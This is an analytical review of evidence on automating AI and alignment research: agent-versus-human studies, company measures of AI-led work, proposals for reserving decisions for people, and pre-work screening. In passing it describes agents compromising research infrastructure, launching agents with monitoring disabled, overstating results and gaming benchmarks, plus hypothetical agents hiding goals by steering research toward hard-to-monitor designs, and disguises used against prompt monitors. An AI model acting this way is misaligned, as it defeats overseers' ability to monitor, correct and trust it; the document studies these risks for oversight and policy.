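Chen and colleagues rightly don't regard this as a direct comparison. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the general-ability check and scored above zero, a problem that one round of feedback might fix. Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers, compare the agents' best method in each run with the average human idea. The agents' lead over the best human idea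 was about 20%.

A fairer test was whether human ideas made good starting points. In 30 runs, the agents received one researcher's idea and had to implement it faithfully before changing it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two sets reached similar scores. For jailbreaks, the researchers also did seven runs each with no human idea, one idea shared by the whole team, and a different idea for each of the five agents. The teams without human ideas scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

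This seems to contradict the weak-to-strong study, where giving each agent a different direction helped the team work faster and reach a higher final score. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and finished with a little under three times the human baseline.

The kind of guidance probably explains much of the difference. The earlier directions were deliberately vague, while the August ideas were complete methods. For example, one agent in the earlier study was told to try interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was told to think about reweighting the data. Wen and colleagues also tried starting agents from specific ideas, which Claude had generated, and found, in agreement with the August study, that this worked much worse than vague directions.

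The assigned ideas also had no lasting effect on how varied the August teams' approaches were. Chen and colleagues measured variety using entropy, which can be converted into a number of equally popular approaches. Teams with five different ideas started with the equivalent of 3.7 approaches, compared with 2.8 for teams sharing one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half all the teams were down to about 1.3. Every agent could see a shared leaderboard and was free to abandon its starting idea, so most moved to whichever approach was winning.

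For jailbreaks, that may have been the right decision. Published methods already worked, and the agents mostly had to refine them. Existing methods for weak-to-strong supervision recovered only about a fifth of the gap, so a team that settled early could miss a larger improvement. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different models and instructions. The earlier result is also weaker evidence, because it compared one team of nine with another, and Chen and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs of the same set-up.

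Neither result shows that agents can do without human judgement. All the August agents began with a survey of published research, and 98% of their sycophancy methods used a single published technique. Chen and colleagues say their comparison tests only whether it matters who picks the starting direction, not whether human ideas help. In both studies, people chose the failures, the benchmarks and the grounds for rejection. The August researchers suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the results.

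### When no benchmark can settle the matter

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think this division of labour will fail on the questions that matter most. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. They are concerned about the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

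The main example is deciding whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Researchers can't release a powerful system to see whether it does harm, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much can be inferred about the real system from each result and combine the results into an overall estimate of risk.

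The argument is that AI agents will make mistakes in this work that people are unlikely to notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones judges miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might, for instance, give a test file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested for scheming. And agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

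Combining the evidence is a separate problem, because studies that are each sound on their own terms can still lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of missing a danger that exists. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would miss the danger if that assumption were false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Agents with the same underlying model and training are likely to share assumptions.

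In most of science, later work exposes mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because a dangerous system may be released before later work corrects an over-optimistic assessment.

Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that their own task is comparatively safe because an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works. Their results only partly support that. A benchmark can show whether a score rose but not whether the score still reflects what people care about, and in the single-benchmark trials it no longer did. The researchers also say it was hard to foresee which benchmarks would lead to general improvements. Choosing them was a fuzzy task on which the crisp one depended, and so was choosing PGR.

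However, both teams found their problems within days and at little cost, by running a method on a benchmark it hadn't seen or by reading what the agent had done. Bowkis and colleagues expect this ordinary error correction to be missing, but it worked here because another test was always available. Carlsmith (2025) makes a related case for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, arguing that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. The two Anthropic studies seem to fall in that category, so they are weak evidence about the kind of work that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

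They do contain a mild version of the shared-assumption problem. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 powered the research agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final review for cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the Petri audits. A blind spot common to Claude models could affect all of these. Some benchmarks used fixed rules instead of an AI judge, which limits this risk.

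The production test deserves particular caution for this reason. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours reducing the same ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, close to the 72% that the released model reached after full alignment training. But the agent was optimising its results on the Petri audit, so the audit no longer served as an independent test, even though the result looks far better than the half-point gain in the weak-to-strong study. The researchers also haven't checked whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

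### When agents write the measure too

Bowkis and colleagues give PGR as an example of a measure that people wrote and agents optimised, and they expect agents to eventually write their own measures. Any flaw in those measures would carry over into all the later research that used them.

Early evidence suggests that agents can build usable measures but not very reliable ones. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to design a cheap test that would rank AI models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own work and $100 for trying out questions. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and the best tests put about 75% of these in the right order, leaving roughly 20 wrong. Guessing would get 50% right, and the ceiling is about 91% because the established benchmarks disagree with one another.

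A simple sample of 120 public questions, drawn to quotas set by people, ordered about 68% of pairs correctly. Only four of the eight agents that completed the task beat it on ordering. The test that best reproduced scores on the benchmarks its designer could see was not the best on the hidden benchmarks. One agent had adjusted its question weights to match the visible results so closely that six of its 20 questions about professional work determined almost all of the score in that area.

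An agent improving its own work would probably find this harder still, because it would be comparing versions that differ only slightly. The agents in the study also had the advantage of trying to match 14 benchmarks that people had already written, so the study doesn't show whether an agent could design a good measure for something nobody has measured before.

Du and colleagues come closer to that, with more encouraging results. Their system, SAGA, lets agents revise the objectives during a search. One agent examines the best candidates and reports their flaws, another proposes new objectives, and a third turns these into scoring software. In the antibiotic project, people supplied the initial goals of high potency, low toxicity and a new chemical structure. Running without human help, the system detected that its most active molecules looked less and less like drugs, and that many contained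 groups of atoms that the body breaks down quickly. It added a score for metabolic stability, and experts later confirmed that the score was correct.

So agents can repair the kind of fault that the fixed objectives had produced. In several of SAGA's projects, the fully automatic mode did about as well as the modes with feedback from scientists. This is evidence that a person does not have to write every part of the objective. In a long search, an agent may well notice a bad objective sooner than a person would.

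However, chemists could test SAGA's objectives in a laboratory. They made 28 of the molecules, and four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a compound that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane. Only one of the four had little toxicity to human cells at an effective dose. In a separate project, three of 24 designed antibody fragments bound to their target. The laboratory tests showed that most of the candidates failed, and nothing an agent wrote into the scoring software could change those results.

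A hidden test set doesn't provide the same protection if it comes from the same source as the objective, as one drawn from the care project's cost records would. If agents write the objective, the most valuable thing people can keep is probably a test from a different source that the agents can't see or change.

Some faults still have no test. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which evaluates agents on long AI research tasks, warns that rewarding performance alone may reinforce shortcuts and calls for feedback that also rewards novelty, validity and generality. All three are hard to score. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure, so an agent has nothing to optimise against. They propose software that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.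 That would automate most of the work of writing a measure, but someone would still have to find the first examples and recognise them as a failure.

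## Who sets research direction inside AI companies

In both Anthropic studies, people chose which alignment problems the agents worked on. It is harder to tell how much of an AI company's research people still choose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures that mostly measure how much work agents do, and an agent can do all the work on a problem it had no part in choosing.

### What the companies count

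Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads comes closest to measuring who sets research direction. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate computing power. By the first measure, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

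The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned its automation level (AL). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was fully autonomous.

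"Leads" means AL4, at which a person still makes the high-level request. The share of AL4 work could therefore reach 100% without an agent ever choosing a research goal. Anthropic has published only totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 26% includes decisions about what to study. The rise since February is probably real, although a threshold can exaggerate such a change if many tasks move from just below it to just above.

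OpenAI measures effort instead. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent runtime for every eight hours of human work, including the runtime of agents that other agents started. By November, the figure had risen to 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Because the measure counts runtime rather than results, an agent that repeats a failed experiment all night adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

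OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text agents produced. This is only mildly reassuring, because important decisions can be very short. The sentence that moved Fujimura's agent from computer systems to societal problems would add almost nothing to the planning share.

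The company's data on human intervention are more useful. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully between January and July needed at least one intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They still failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI described people as central to AI development.

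Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure counts a person who rejected an agent's whole plan the same as one who corrected a single line. The other 12% may be routine updates, which would not show who sets research direction. The 88% is compatible with Anthropic's 26% because one counts code changes and the other counts kinds of work.

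The one substantial outside assessment comes from METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. Most of this came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

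Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. But the findings fit the companies' own accounts. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals.

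### The next step in 129 research sessions

Anthropic has also tried to measure whether Claude's research judgment is improving. Its staff examined sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude worked on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the researcher made a choice that temporarily sidetracked the session. They showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

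Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

The sample favours the models because it contains only moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. Anthropic says so, and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. There, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. How a model would compare with people over a whole project therefore depends on how often people choose badly. If a share p of decisions resembles the first sample and the rest resemble the second, the model has the better idea in this share of cases:

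0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

The model would win half the time only if p, the share of people's decisions that were poor, were about 0.68. If a fifth were poor, it would win about 29% of the time. The estimate is rough because the 20% figure is for Anthropic's models in general and many real decisions fall between the two samples.

The judge's hindsight probably also helped the models. The judge knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure, because both models had these advantages. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the gain is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

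Somebody had already decided what to investigate before any of these moments. Anthropic describes how its employees progress from carrying out specified tasks, to finding their own approach to a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. The comparison tests something like the middle stage. In the care project, that would mean deciding which records to examine after an odd result, rather than whether to build the tool.

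Even so, a series of small decisions can change a project's goal, as happened at CarCorp. If agents make more of those decisions, they can influence the research question even if no one asked them to choose it.

### Can agents carry a research idea through?

Agents do less well on longer tests. In the Epoch AI test where two agents were caught rerunning training until they got lucky, Owen and Bye asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, but still didn't fully solve the task.

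These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, in which agents far outperformed people. Part of the explanation may be that Epoch AI's agents were held to a much higher human standard. They had to match a new method that had already proved successful, whereas the people in Anthropic's experiment only tuned existing methods.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions, so they couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions is a tiny sample, and the original authors may have favoured the approaches they would have taken themselves, though they were also unusually well placed to recognise a good answer. Since the agents managed the engineering, they probably struggled with deciding what to do or what the results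 meant.

A model can be good at choosing the next step and still fail at a long project. If a project needed 20 good decisions in a row and an agent made each one correctly 90% of the time, it would succeed only about 12% of the time. Real projects allow more room to correct mistakes, and the work in Anthropic's sample eventually got back on course after every detour. But an agent has to notice a mistake before it can correct it, and Owen and Bye's agents wrote reports that overstated what they had achieved.

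These tests suggest that replacing people with today's agents would often lead to worse research. They provide almost no evidence about safety, because nobody tested whether the agents, or the researchers they were compared with, would recognise that a promising line of research was dangerous.

### From work to review to decisions

Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies will let AI agents set research direction. They call this process "Handoff" and divide it into doing research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. In their account, companies delegate the research first, then most of the review, because people can't review research as quickly as agents produce it. Human decisions then become the slowest part of the process.

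The economic pressure behind this comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If people keep a share h of the original work and agents do the rest s times faster, the overall speedup is:

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If agents work 100 times faster than people and people keep 20% of the work, the whole process runs about 4.8 times faster. The speedup is about 9 times if people keep 10%, about 17 if they keep 5%, and 100 if they keep none. A company therefore gains the most speed by handing over the last few decisions left to people.

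So far, the three parts have moved at very different rates. The table splits decision-making into direction-setting and authorization, as Pistillo and colleagues do.

| Part of the process | Observed by November 2026 | Projected by Pistillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Claude wrote over 90% of the code merged at Anthropic | Agents do all of it |
| Reviewing the work | On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, people read about 50 of an estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week | Agents do all of it |
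| Setting direction | Agents choose experiments in some projects; people set high-level goals | Agents set research agendas |
| Authorizing major steps | Senior staff decide | Agents approve training runs and deployments |

The evidence for the first two rows is good, but Pistillo and colleagues sometimes overstate the third and fourth. In their summary, they take the 26% figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. The figure doesn't show this, and later in the report they say that decision-making is the least advanced part of Handoff and that humans still control major decisions.

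Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment as an early sign that agents are taking over decisions, because the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic said of the same project that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". They agree on the facts but define direction-setting differently. Anthropic means choosing the problem and the scoring rule. Pistillo and colleagues also include choosing the experiments, so agents had taken over part of direction-setting only under their broader definition.

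Pistillo and colleagues say that companies expect to complete Handoff in 2027 or 2028. By the paper's definition, Handoff is complete when AI develops its successors with no human direction, review or authorization. OpenAI's published plan falls short of this, because the automated AI researcher the company plans to have by March 2028 would work under human supervision. OpenAI could miss that target or remove the supervision later.

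### How an agent could hide its goals

A reviewer can compare an agent's work with the goal a person set for it. If agents choose their own goals, the reviewer may no longer know what an agent is trying to achieve, let alone whether its methods are sound.

Pistillo and colleagues write that an agent with goals of its own could, for example, steer research towards model designs that are hard to monitor, approve safety experiments that waste resources, or use computing power to improve its own hacking skills. If it also influenced how its successor was trained and tested, the next model might inherit its goals and be better at pursuing them.

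A reviewer could easily mistake choices like these for ordinary scientific judgment. An agent might recommend a model design that is hard to monitor and justify it by saying, accurately, that the design is 10% more efficient. Researchers often disagree about which experiment to run next, so an odd choice isn't strong evidence of a hidden goal. A reviewer would probably need to look at many decisions together, including which projects the agent chose not to pursue.

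Agents have already broken rules inside AI companies. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI's agents launched other agents with monitoring disabled. But they give no example of an agent steering a company's research agenda towards a hidden goal, and they label their diagram of inherited misalignment illustrative. The lack of examples isn't very reassuring, because few agents have had the opportunity and a successful attempt would be hard to detect.

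Agents could also distort a research agenda without hiding anything. If they preferred problems with a clear score, a company that let them set priorities might do a lot of work on failures that already had benchmarks and little on new failures. Each project could be useful while the agenda as a whole neglected the most serious risks. People have this bias too, as Anthropic's choice of weak-to-strong supervision showed.

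### Measuring who sets direction

Pistillo and colleagues want an American government centre for AI standards to develop common rules for reporting Handoff. They propose two measures of direction-setting.

The first is the automation level of each category of task, with a flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag matters because a company-wide average can hide a fully automated line. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and agents lead 26 of the 100 tasks. They might lead two or three tasks in every line, leaving people closely involved in all of them, or they might lead every task in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. The company would report 26% in both cases, but only the second would trigger the flag.

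The flag depends on how a company divides up its research. If it combines two projects into one line, a single human-led task in either project will clear the flag for both. Companies would also rate themselves on a scale that Epoch AI admits is subjective. Independent assessors, which Pistillo and colleagues recommend, could help with both problems. However, METR's experience at Anthropic shows how little of the evidence the public might see.

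The second measure covers the resources that agents can use without approval, including computing power for their own experiments, access to training runs, and access to the tests that companies use to evaluate models. An agent with a bad research agenda can't do much harm if its only job is to make code run faster, but it could affect every later model if it can design new models and change how the company evaluates them.

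Limits on individual agents wouldn't be enough. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August. If each could spend $100 a day without asking (an invented figure), together they could spend $3 million a day. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to count what groups of agents could do if they coordinated.

A limit on computing power could also partly replace the check that scarce staff time used to provide, because someone would have to decide whether a project is worth the computing power it needs. This works only for projects that need a lot of it, and a harmful study could need as little as Fujimura's.

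### Decisions reserved for people

The reserved decisions that Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose could include:

- approving a costly training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
- choosing a partly trained model as the basis for further development
- delaying or pausing work because of a risk assessment
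- shutting down agents or training runs, or retiring a model

Companies would also report any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for humans, and test whether the people in charge reject deliberately flawed proposals. It isn't clear which decisions companies would reserve. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but hasn't specified which ones.

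Nothing on this list reserves the choice of research question for people, so an agent that ran only small experiments and deployed nothing might never need permission. This seems deliberate, since Pistillo and colleagues treat direction-setting as something to measure and authorization as something to restrict. But the people making the reserved decisions would mostly catch a bad question late, when a project needed a lot of computing power or was ready for use.

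The care project shows the weakness of relying on late approval. A hospital could require its medical director to approve the finished tool, but an agent would have chosen cost as the target months earlier. The director might see good accuracy figures and no obvious fault. The director could still reject the tool, but would have to find a problem that the developers of the real tool missed.

### The case against reserving more

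One objection is that agents haven't taken over the decisions that matter. People at the leading companies still choose the main goals, and the tests of research judgment suggest that they have good reason to. Anthropic considers the related objection that Claude is only a capable assistant if it can't choose problems well. The company replies that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, so agents can speed up research a great deal even if they never learn to choose problems well.

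This reply also shows how human control could weaken while people still formally set direction. Each researcher at Anthropic now steers far more work than before, and the company has many more ideas than it can pursue. Based on OpenAI's figures, if its researchers did nothing except supervise agents, they would have had about 155 minutes for each agent-workday in August and about 84 in November. They have other work, so the true figures must be lower.

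The other objection is that waiting for people slows useful research. IFP, an American think tank, points out that slowing AI progress could delay economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. There is evidence of delay inside the companies too. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

That figure probably overstates how much reserving high-level decisions for people would slow research. It covers waiting for any kind of human input, and a company chooses its main research goals much less often than its staff answer an agent's questions. Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the process stops while people decide, but many researchers run several agents at once, so other work can continue.

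OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a restriction can delay one kind of research without greatly reducing the total. The company limited its Astra model to more secure research environments over concerns about its hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The overall loss to research was probably small, although OpenAI measured computing power and not the value of the work.

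The same episode points to a risk in reserving particular decisions for humans. If people must approve research on one topic or one kind of model, agents and researchers may shift to work that doesn't need approval. Sometimes that is the purpose of the rule, but the replacement work could carry its own risks.

IFP proposes that policymakers identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as developing new applications. Agents could continue to choose most research questions, and companies would not have to slow down in areas where the danger was low.

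This would take less work than asking people to approve every question, but somebody would have to recognise which projects fell into a dangerous category. When an agent chooses its own question, that probably means reading its candidate questions or research plan before the experiments begin.

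## Checks before the work starts

Reviewing a research plan before the experiments begin helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad plan. AI developers have built software to review plans, Stanford has appointed a human panel, and lawmakers have written rules about what developers must consider. Most of these checks rely on what the author chose to include in the proposal.

### Software that screens research goals

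Google's AI co-scientist automatically screens each research goal before its agents start work, and rejects any it judges potentially unsafe. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) explains that the system also reviews every hypothesis its agents generate and drops those that fail, so the user never sees them. Another agent monitors the overall direction of the research and can alert the user. The reviews produce written explanations that people can audit later.

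Google tested the system on 1,200 adversarial research goals in 40 topic areas and about 2,000 safe ones, and reports that it passed all the checks. If it rejected every adversarial goal, its true miss rate for goals of that kind is probably below 0.25% (3 ÷ 1,200, the usual 95% limit when a test finds no failures). At that rate, it would miss at most about one of the 400 harmful proposals in the earlier example. But Google hasn't released the goals, so outsiders can't tell how hard the adversarial ones were to recognise. The paper calls the testing preliminary and warns that language models may not share experts' judgement in specialised fields.

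*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar screen in more detail and reports less reassuring results. Its test set has 240 risky research tasks, 40 in each of six scientific fields. A quarter of the tasks are openly malicious. In the others, the user hides a harmful purpose, the work could do harm by accident, or the procedure is hazardous in itself. Language models suggested the tasks and human experts checked them. Another 120 tasks test whether agents operate simulated laboratory equipment safely.

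SafeScientist's prompt monitor uses two checks, one for dangerous content and one for known tricks, and rejects a request if either check flags it. The researchers compared it with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on plain and disguised requests.

| How the request was presented | Rejected by GPT-4o | Rejected by SafeScientist's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 65.0% | 86.7% |
| Split into pieces | 58.3% | 86.3% |
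| Translated into Sindhi | 0.4% | 67.9% |
| Encoded as a string of letters and digits | 2.1% | 53.8% |

The top row is the most relevant here because an agent proposing its own project would normally have no reason to disguise it. The lower rows matter more if a person is trying to misuse the agent.

The researchers also compared whole systems on 20 of the biology tasks. SafeScientist refused 90% of them, Agent Laboratory refused 15%, and The AI Scientist refused none. SafeScientist scored 4.83 out of 5 for safety, compared with 3.30 with the prompt monitor switched off. Every refusal automatically scored 5, so the two tasks it accepted must also have averaged about 3.3. The monitor raised the score by refusing tasks, and there is no sign that it made the accepted work safer.

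These refusal rates cover only risky tasks, so a monitor that refused everything would score 100%. Some of the tasks are hazardous work that scientists have good reason to do, such as research involving contact with infectious patients. The monitor has a "warning" label for research that is risky but worth pursuing. However, the published rates don't show how well it separates such work from the rest.

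False alarms could easily outnumber correct refusals. Suppose a screen stops 86.7% of harmful proposals and refuses 5% (an invented figure) of sound ones. Out of 20,000 proposals, 400 of them harmful, it would stop 347 harmful and 980 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its refusals would be correct. It would also let 53 harmful proposals through. In the earlier example, human framing let through only one, because people had made just 200 proposals.

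Software can read all 20,000, but it can catch only the proposals that look dangerous on paper. Some dangers emerge only from a series of steps, and *SciTrace* (2026) adds a check for dangerous sequences of tool use that SafeScientist's own monitor misses. Neither system's tests covered the choice of a bad proxy. "Find the patients who most need extra care" is an admirable research goal, and a safety screen has no obvious reason to reject it.

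### Panels that review proposals

People can ask for information that a proposal leaves out. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review does this for proposals to one of the university's main AI funding programmes. Applicants write a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society, the principles they will follow to reduce those risks, and how the research design reflects those principles. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask the researchers to respond or change their plans. The programme releases the money only after the researchers have completed this process.

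The university created the panel because ordinary ethics committees don't do this kind of review. Under American rules on research with human participants, committees protect the people taking part and should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A team that trains a model on existing records may have no participants, so the rules may not apply to it.

In *Ethics and society review* (2021), Bernstein, Levi and colleagues reported on the first year, which covered 41 proposals. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, a lack of diverse stakeholders in the research plan, dual use (research that could be used for harm as well as good) and poor representation in data. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all said they would submit future projects to it.

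This is the best evidence that reviewing proposals changes them, but it comes from the accounts of researchers who had just received funding through the process, and there was no comparison group of unreviewed projects. Every project eventually got its money, so the panel changed projects but didn't stop any, and nobody has shown that the changes prevented harm.

Even so, a panel that asks about minority groups and representation, as this one did, might discover that cost understates Black patients' needs in the care project, particularly if one member knows about health-care spending. But 41 proposals a year is far fewer than agents could write. The statement would also be less useful if an agent wrote it, because it is partly meant to make researchers think about consequences, and an agent could write a fluent one without anyone having done so.

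Human reviewers can cover more studies by approving a limited set of methods and letting agents choose questions within it. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement for psychology experiments in *Closing the empirical loop*. Their agents formulated hypotheses, designed studies, analysed the results and wrote the papers. A human ethics committee approved the work, and the agents could use only a visual memory task, a mental rotation task and a questionnaire about mental imagery. The software could have launched the study itself, but a person checked the settings and launched it. Two experimenters then monitored messages from the 288 participants.

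The agents then wrote two more studies with new hypotheses, using the same data. One approval can therefore cover several questions. This seems sensible when the main risk comes from what researchers do to participants, but it offers less protection when the risk comes from how people use the answer. A committee could approve research on a set of hospital records without knowing whether an agent would use them to find neglected patients or unprofitable ones.

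### What optimisation can't decide

AutoML tools can search for models that are both accurate and fair by some numerical measure. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that before this search, someone must decide which problem deserves attention, whether the data measure the right thing, which groups might suffer, which meaning of fairness applies, and whether a model is the best remedy. For example, a city could use machine learning to catch people who cheat on welfare claims or to find eligible people who haven't applied. An optimiser can improve either model but can't determine which one the city should build.

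Two common fairness measures show why the choice can't be automatic. In the formulas below, R is the model's yes-or-no prediction, A is the person's group, and Y is the outcome recorded in the data.

Demographic parity: P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1)

Equalized odds: P(R = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(R = 1 | Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of every group. Equalized odds requires it to have the same error rates in every group, measured against the recorded outcome.

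Suppose two groups of 100 patients each include 20 who are seriously ill. All 20 have high medical costs in the first group, but only 12 do in the second, because the other eight receive little treatment. A model that predicts high costs perfectly will select 20 patients from the first group and 12 from the second. It satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors in either group when judged by cost. An AutoML tool using that measure would accept the model, even though it misses eight seriously ill patients.

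Demographic parity would expose the difference, but the software could meet the requirement by adding any eight patients from the neglected group, however healthy. The requirement would also impose equal numbers even if one group really needed less care. Weerts and colleagues point out that the right measure depends on why the groups differ and what harm a mistake would cause, and that measurement problems "cannot be observed from the data alone".

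They propose software that helps people make these decisions. It could flag large differences in recorded outcomes between groups, which may indicate a measurement problem, and warn when a group is too small for reliable predictions. It could prompt users for a datasheet, a document describing a dataset's source and how people collected it. They also recommend deliberate friction, small obstacles that make users think before they accept a default. The software might prompt users to consider whether a different intervention would work better than a model.

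Weerts and colleagues present these as ideas for future systems and don't test how many mistakes the ideas would prevent. A classroom exercise by Black and colleagues suggests that a prompt alone may not be enough. They gave 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, a 45-minute lecture on how development choices cause harm. The students then had half an hour to define a prediction task, describe a possible harm, and suggest its cause and a remedy. Many struggled. Some members of one team confused predicting who would receive an organ transplant with deciding who should. Several teams blamed "biased data" without explaining the bias. Students often proposed human oversight as a remedy but gave little detail about what it would involve.

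These were students working quickly, so experienced developers would probably do better. Black and colleagues propose "pipeline cards" that would document the choices made at each stage of a project. The cards would also give reviewers something more specific to question than a general statement about fairness.

Friction is unlikely to work the same way when an agent operates the software. An agent can fill in a datasheet in seconds, and if it doesn't know how the hospital collected its records, it may write a plausible guess. The software would have to send the prompt to a person who knows the answer and wait for a reply. That would bring back some of the slow conversation between analysts and domain experts that AutoML was supposed to shorten.

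### An experiment with human approval

The experimental evidence is better for HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system in which agents analyse social science data and people approve the main steps. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports 280 complete research runs using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two hundred runs compared the full system with a version without its constraints, and the other 80 tested which constraints made the difference.

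The system has three constraints:

- The language model handles only reasoning tasks, such as suggesting questions and interpreting results.
- Fixed code prepares the data and does the statistics.
- A person has to approve the research question, the strategy for showing cause and effect, and the decision to publish.

Only the last of these involves a person, and only the approval of the question happens when the problem is set. In the unconstrained version, the model wrote its own code for data and statistics, and the work moved from one stage to the next without approval.

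Three experts, who didn't know which version had produced each study, judged whether it was feasible, whether its causal reasoning was credible, and whether its claims matched its results. They found critical failures in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones. The difference was largest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%. The researchers suggest that constraints help most with data the model has rarely encountered. That is plausible, but the experiment included only four datasets.

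The 16% failure rate understates how many studies were flawed, because the researchers counted a run as a success if a person refused to publish a flawed study. That is a reasonable way to measure what reaches the public. But 35% of the constrained runs failed the test of causal reasoning, so at least 19 of the 100 had a serious flaw without counting as failures. If those runs are included, the constraints reduced flawed work from 72% to 35% at best. Much of the further drop to 16% probably came from people refusing to publish.

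The 80 additional runs separated human approval from fixed code, with 20 runs in each condition.

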